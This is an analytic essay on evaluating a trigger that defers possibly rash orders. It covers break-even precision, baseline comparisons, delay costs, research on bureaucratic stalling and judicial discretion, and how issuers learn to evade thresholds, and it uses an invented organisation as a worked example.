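Write L for the loss the organisation avoids when a rash order doesn't go out, r for the probability that deferral leads the issuer to withdraw it, and C for the cost of delaying any other order. If a share p of deferred orders are rash, the average deferral saves p × r × L and costs (1 − p) × C. The saving is larger when:

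p > C / (C + rL)

If L is 50C and r is 0.3, then rL is 15C and the break-even precision is 1/16, or 6.25%. The trigger's precision of 28% is well above that. Over a year, the trigger saves 28 × 15C = 420C and loses 72C, for a net gain of 348C.

The value of r should include only withdrawals that wouldn't have happened in time without the pause. The organisation's issuers reconsidered and withdrew 12 of the 28 rash orders. If they would have cancelled four of those in time anyway, the pause stopped eight, which makes r about 0.3. This estimate is cautious because it leaves out the rash orders that issuers changed. A clearer notice that doubled r would lower the break-even precision to 3.2% and more than double the gain.

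Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when a test result justifies a biopsy. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That limit sets the threshold at 10% and implies that missing such a cancer is nine times worse than doing a needless biopsy. An evaluator can likewise ask board members how many orders they would hold to catch one rash one, which is easier to answer than a question about L and C in dollars. If their answers range from 5 to 30, the break-even precision ranges from 20% to 3.3%. The trigger's 28% precision meets every member's standard, but it would fail the 20% standard if the panel had been too strict and the true precision was 17%.

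An F score, which some tests of AI agents use to combine precision and recall, cannot replace this calculation. Suppose a stricter trigger defers only 25 orders, 18 of them rash. Its precision is 72% and its recall is 45%, so its F1 score is 55%, compared with 40% for the original trigger. But it gains only 18 × 15C − 7C = 263C, which is 85C less than the original. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found the same problem with cancer tests. When missing a cancer was much worse than a needless biopsy, F1 ranked the most useful of four tests last.

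### What to compare the trigger with

A gain of 348C means the trigger is better than no delay. It should also beat random deferral at the same rate, a fixed wait for every order, and whatever human subordinates already do. The table compares the three that an evaluator can calculate, keeping r at 0.3.

| Loss from a rash order (L) | No delay | 100 random deferrals | The trigger | Same wait for all 2,000 orders |
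|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5C | 0 | −95C | −30C | −1,900C |
| 50C | 0 | −68C | +348C | −1,360C |
| 200C | 0 | +22C | +1,608C | +440C |
| 600C | 0 | +262C | +4,968C | +5,240C |

If L is below about 8.6C, the organisation should delay nothing. Also delaying the 1,900 orders that the trigger lets through would catch 12 more rash orders and hold up 1,888 others. This is worthwhile when 12 × 0.3 × L is more than 1,888C, which means L is above roughly 524C.

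The case for delaying every order is fragile, though, because it assumes that issuers would read 2,000 notices as carefully as 100. With L at 600C, the trigger becomes the better option again if the extra notices reduce r from 0.30 to 0.28. An organisation that fears ruin from one kind of order would do better to delay every order of that kind and leave the rest to the trigger.

The fixed wait should also have a sensible length, because a three-day wait for every order is easy to beat. If an hour's wait does 1/72 as much harm as a three-day wait and r is only 0.05, delaying all 2,000 orders by an hour gains about 73C. This is much less than the trigger gains, but it needs no criterion.

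The organisation has to choose even when the evidence is thin. Vickers and colleagues argue that it is rational to choose the option with the highest expected value whether or not the difference is statistically significant. They compare this to taking a bus route that averages 30 minutes instead of one that averages 35. Wide intervals are a reason to collect more data before the next decision.

### Costs that grow with time

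Using a single figure for C means assuming that every pause is equally long and equally harmful. A longer pause gives issuers more time to reconsider, but the extra days usually help less than the first. The table shows how this might work if each day of delay does the same harm.

| Length of hold | r | Cost of each needless pause | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.20 | 0.33C | 256C |
| 3 days | 0.30 | 1C | 348C |
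| 7 days | 0.35 | 2.33C | 322C |

Three days is the best of these lengths by a small margin. If missed deadlines make each day of delay more damaging than the last, so that the total loss rises with the square of the time, a seven-day hold gains only 98C. The organisation can estimate r for each length by randomly assigning hold lengths to low-stakes orders.

Orders also wait longer when they need the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one human, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period. Each unfinished task has its own cost per period of waiting, and notifying the human and the time an answer takes have separate costs. In the simplest case, where agents can do nothing until they have an answer, the human should start with the task that is most expensive to delay. Suppose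 three held orders lose $1,000, $300 and $100 for each day they wait, and an issuer decides one at the end of each day. Starting with the most expensive and ending with the cheapest costs $1,900 in total, while the reverse costs $3,700.

The best sequence of tasks is harder to find when agents can continue with other work or might find the answer themselves. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task alone is always best in this situation. Their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other, produced average costs 18% to 31% lower than three common rules in 864 simulated cases. Their model also suggests that letting work continue during the pause could lower C at little expense. If staff draft the cancellation letter and collect quotes from other suppliers while an order is on hold, a confirmed order can go out as soon as the hold ends.

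A few urgent orders can matter more than all the others. Suppose that two of the 72 needless pauses each did 200C of harm because they delayed an evacuation or left a stolen password in use. The year's needless pauses would then do 470C of harm instead of 72C, and the trigger's gain of 348C would become a loss of 50C. The evaluator should therefore list the most harmful delays individually instead of relying on an average.

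An emergency release would solve most of this problem. The issuer could send an order at once by writing down why it can't wait, and someone would check the reason afterwards. Some issuers would misuse the release, but even if they sent five rash orders along with the two urgent ones, the trigger would still produce a net gain of 23 × 15C − 70C = 275C.

### What human stalling selects

There is good evidence that officials delay orders, but much less evidence that they selectively delay the worst ones, as many people assume experienced officials do.

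The largest study, *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) by the political scientist Rachel Potter, examined more than 11,000 regulations from 150 US federal bureaus. Agencies moved more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to oppose them, and faster when the political climate was favourable. According to Potter, the complexity of the rules doesn't explain the pattern. Agencies write these rules themselves, so an agency that waits for a friendlier Congress is protecting its own policy. This kind of delay depends on political conditions rather than on whether a rule is rash.

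Politics can slow work down even if nobody decides to stall. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) compared contracts overseen by the same US procurement officers in years when the officers' party did and didn't match the president's. Under a president of the other party, cost overruns were about 6% larger than average, and complex contracts were more likely to run late. Spenkuch and colleagues think lower morale is the likeliest cause. This pattern follows party mismatch, regardless of whether the contracts were a good idea.

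Presidents also delay the rules they inherit, though they do so openly. Brookings' *Regulatory delay across administrations* counts major rules from each outgoing president's final year. Trump delayed 26 of the 130 rules that the Obama administration issued in its last seven weeks (20%), but only seven of the 340 it issued earlier in its final year (2%). He seems to have targeted hasty rules, since outgoing administrations often rush rules out in their last weeks. But politics could also explain the pattern, because last-minute rules tend to be more controversial, and all nine rules that Obama delayed came from agencies with a conservative outlook. Practical difficulties are another possible explanation, since 97% of Trump's delays came while the agency had no permanent head.

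Some evidence suggests that extra time would help. Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, found that rules finished faster appeared more likely to lose when challenged in court. That supports slowing some rules down, but it doesn't show that officials choose the rules that need more time.

Accounts of officials who ignored presidential orders are closer to the stalling that a trigger might replace. Olivia Troye, a former national security official, recalled staff agreeing to hold off on the president's instructions to see whether the idea passed (Megerian, 2025, *In Trump's first term, his orders often went ignored—not this time*). A former White House official told Government Executive that staff felt able to sit quietly on a presidential tweet if it might be meant for another agency. These officials chose to stall orders that the president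 might forget or that someone else could be blamed for ignoring. An order that its issuer forgets within a week was probably given without much thought, so this method may catch some rash orders, but it would miss any that the issuer keeps asking about.

People disagree about how common such stalling is. In Grossmann's interview *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above*, the sociologist Jaime Kucinskas says slow-walking was rare among the 77 current and former federal workers she interviewed. She recruited some of them through protest marches and spoke to no Republicans, so she expected to find more resistance than usual. America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp* draws on former Trump appointees who describe career staff deliberately delaying the president's priorities. Civil servants have a reason to understate stalling, and appointees may mistake ordinary slowness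 for sabotage. Neither source provides a list of stalled orders that a panel could label.

The most direct evidence on selectivity comes from an experiment in which Hollibaugh, Miles and Newswander asked federal employees how likely they were to carry out hypothetical instructions or resist them, for instance by delaying as long as possible (Federal Times, 2019). Employees were 17 percentage points less likely to say they would comply if they thought the policy was the worst solution to a problem rather than the best. The risk of punishment made almost no difference, though it might in real life.

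Even if "the worst solution" meant the same as "rash", the 17-point gap wouldn't determine the precision of stalling. Suppose the invented organisation's staff stalled 10% of sound orders and 27% of rash ones. They would delay 196 sound orders and about 11 rash ones, a precision of 5%, which is below break-even. If they instead stalled 1% of sound orders and 18% of rash ones, the gap would be the same but precision would be 27%.

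Stalling can also do more harm per order than an open pause, because a stalled order may never be carried out. If a sound order is worth 10C and staff never carry out one in five of the orders they stall, each needless stall causes an average loss of 2C on top of the delay.

### The case for human judgment

A written criterion can include only what its designer thought of, while a deputy may know that the director has just come out of a bitter divorce hearing, or that the replacement supplier belongs to a cousin. An issuer can also learn to write orders that avoid a $50,000 threshold, but would find it harder to disguise an order from a colleague of ten years.

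Research on bail decisions shows that such knowledge can be valuable and that few people use it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the better judges considered relevant facts the algorithm left out, such as drug problems and the ability to pay bail. The weaker judges became stricter with everyone after hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious crime while on release.

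Workload affects human discretion too. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied caseworkers in St. Louis who assign homeless households to shelters or scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers departed from the usual assignment rule more often when places had just become free, on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern. Their theoretical model is more favourable to human judgment. In it, someone with a limited number of overrides should use one only if it would achieve more now than it probably would later. If a few cases matter far more than the rest, it is best to save overrides for those. An official who can stall only two or three orders a year before anyone notices might save those delays for the worst orders.

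An organisation can test its own staff with a silent run. Before they learn what the trigger did, officials privately mark the orders they would slow down, and a blind panel labels those orders in the same way as the trigger's. Suppose they mark 100 orders, of which 20 are rash. Their choices are worth 20 × 15C − 80C = 220C, which is less than the trigger's. But if the trigger let through 70 of those orders, including eight rash ones, holding these 70 as well would gain another 8 × 15C − 62C = 58C. The organisation should then keep the trigger and also let officials request an open deferral. It should also check the results for each official, since the bail study suggests that a few people may account for most of the benefit.

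The result would apply only to that organisation at that time, because how often officials stall changes with the rules on dismissal. American University (2026) reports that people in some US government jobs can now be dismissed for failing to implement the administration's policies, so a stalling rate from 2018 is a poor guide to what officials would do today. In an experiment with Brazilian officials described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, resistance to undemocratic pressure depended partly on backing from unions and professional networks.

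### How results decay

A trigger's measured precision and recall become less reliable once it is in use, because issuers learn to avoid it. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies choose potential contractors themselves for contracts below certain values, and found that contract values then bunched just under the new limits. Tas (2019) found that 10% to 13% of the European Union public authorities examined had probably kept cost estimates just below a threshold. Prices of contracts below the threshold were 18% to 28% higher at authorities that seemed to do this, so the contracts that escape a rule may be worse than average.

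Rewording a proposal can also help it avoid review. Mendelson and Wiener (2014) discuss how US agencies may avoid White House review, for instance by framing an action so that it falls below the threshold, though researchers dispute how often this happens. Agencies' use of exemptions also depends on whether the procedures are likely to be enforced in court. Raso (2019), in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, found that agencies used legal exemptions to skip procedures such as public comment for more than 90% of rules when a lawsuit was unlikely, and less often as lawsuits became more likely.

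Avoidance can raise a trigger's precision even as the trigger catches fewer rash orders. Suppose the invented organisation's issuers learn to avoid deferral by rewording 10 of the 28 rash orders and 36 of the 72 others. The trigger now defers 54 orders, of which 18 are rash, so precision rises from 28% to 33%. But recall falls from 70% to 45%, and the yearly gain falls from 348C to 234C. Only a fresh random sample of undeferred orders would reveal these declines. Adding together all payments to one recipient within a month would stop issuers from splitting a payment to avoid the trigger.

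Issuers and reviewers also tire of alarms, just as Twitter's users cancelled fewer posts with each further prompt. If r falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the break-even precision rises to 16.7% and the trigger gains only 68C. If r falls below about 0.05, the trigger does more harm than good even if its precision stays the same. Some organisations also loosen their rules when people are busy. Wang and colleagues mention that when staffing is tight, OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate a case. A trigger with an adjustable threshold needs a separate estimate for each setting.

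The mix of orders also changes, which can affect which trigger is best. In a calm year with only ten rash orders, the original trigger gains about 32C, while the stricter one that deferred 25 orders gains about 60C, assuming that each keeps its recall and false alarm rate. Assel and Vickers show the same reversal with cancer tests. When 20% of patients had cancer, a test that found 99% of cancers was the best choice for a doctor willing to do up to ten biopsies per cancer found. When 12.5% had cancer, that test required about 11 extra biopsies for each extra cancer it found compared with a less sensitive test, so the less sensitive test became the better choice.

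### A one-page report

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and recommends only four measures and graphs as essential, including a measure of usefulness such as net benefit. A report on a deferral trigger can also focus on a few measures. The example below uses the invented organisation's figures and estimates recall from a sample, as one would in practice.

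| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The exact rule and cutoff, unchanged since January 1. Designers tried six versions on older orders. |
| Definition | An order is rash if at least two of three reviewers, using only what the issuer could have known, would have stopped or materially changed it. We fixed this definition before seeing any results. |
| Label source | A panel that didn't know the outcomes or which orders the trigger had deferred. Kappa was 0.7. Issuers withdrew 18 of the 100 deferred orders, which we report separately. |
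| Sampling | All 100 deferred orders and a random 300 of the 1,900 others, in which the panel found two misses. |
| Results and intervals | Precision is 28%, or 17% to 35% depending on how strict the panel was. Recall is 69%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 93% if the panel's labels are correct. |
| Assumed costs | The board set L at 50C. We estimated r at 0.3, which gives a break-even precision of 6.25%. The two most expensive delays appear in an appendix. |
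| Comparison | The trigger gains 348C a year. No delay gains nothing, random deferral loses about 68C, and holding every order for three days loses about 1,350C. We haven't yet measured human stalling. |
| Range of costs | The trigger beats both no delay and a three-day hold for every order if L is between about 9C and 500C. |
| Next test | In 12 months, with a fresh random sample. We will test sooner if the rule changes, if the number of deferrals moves by a third, or if withdrawals fall by half. |
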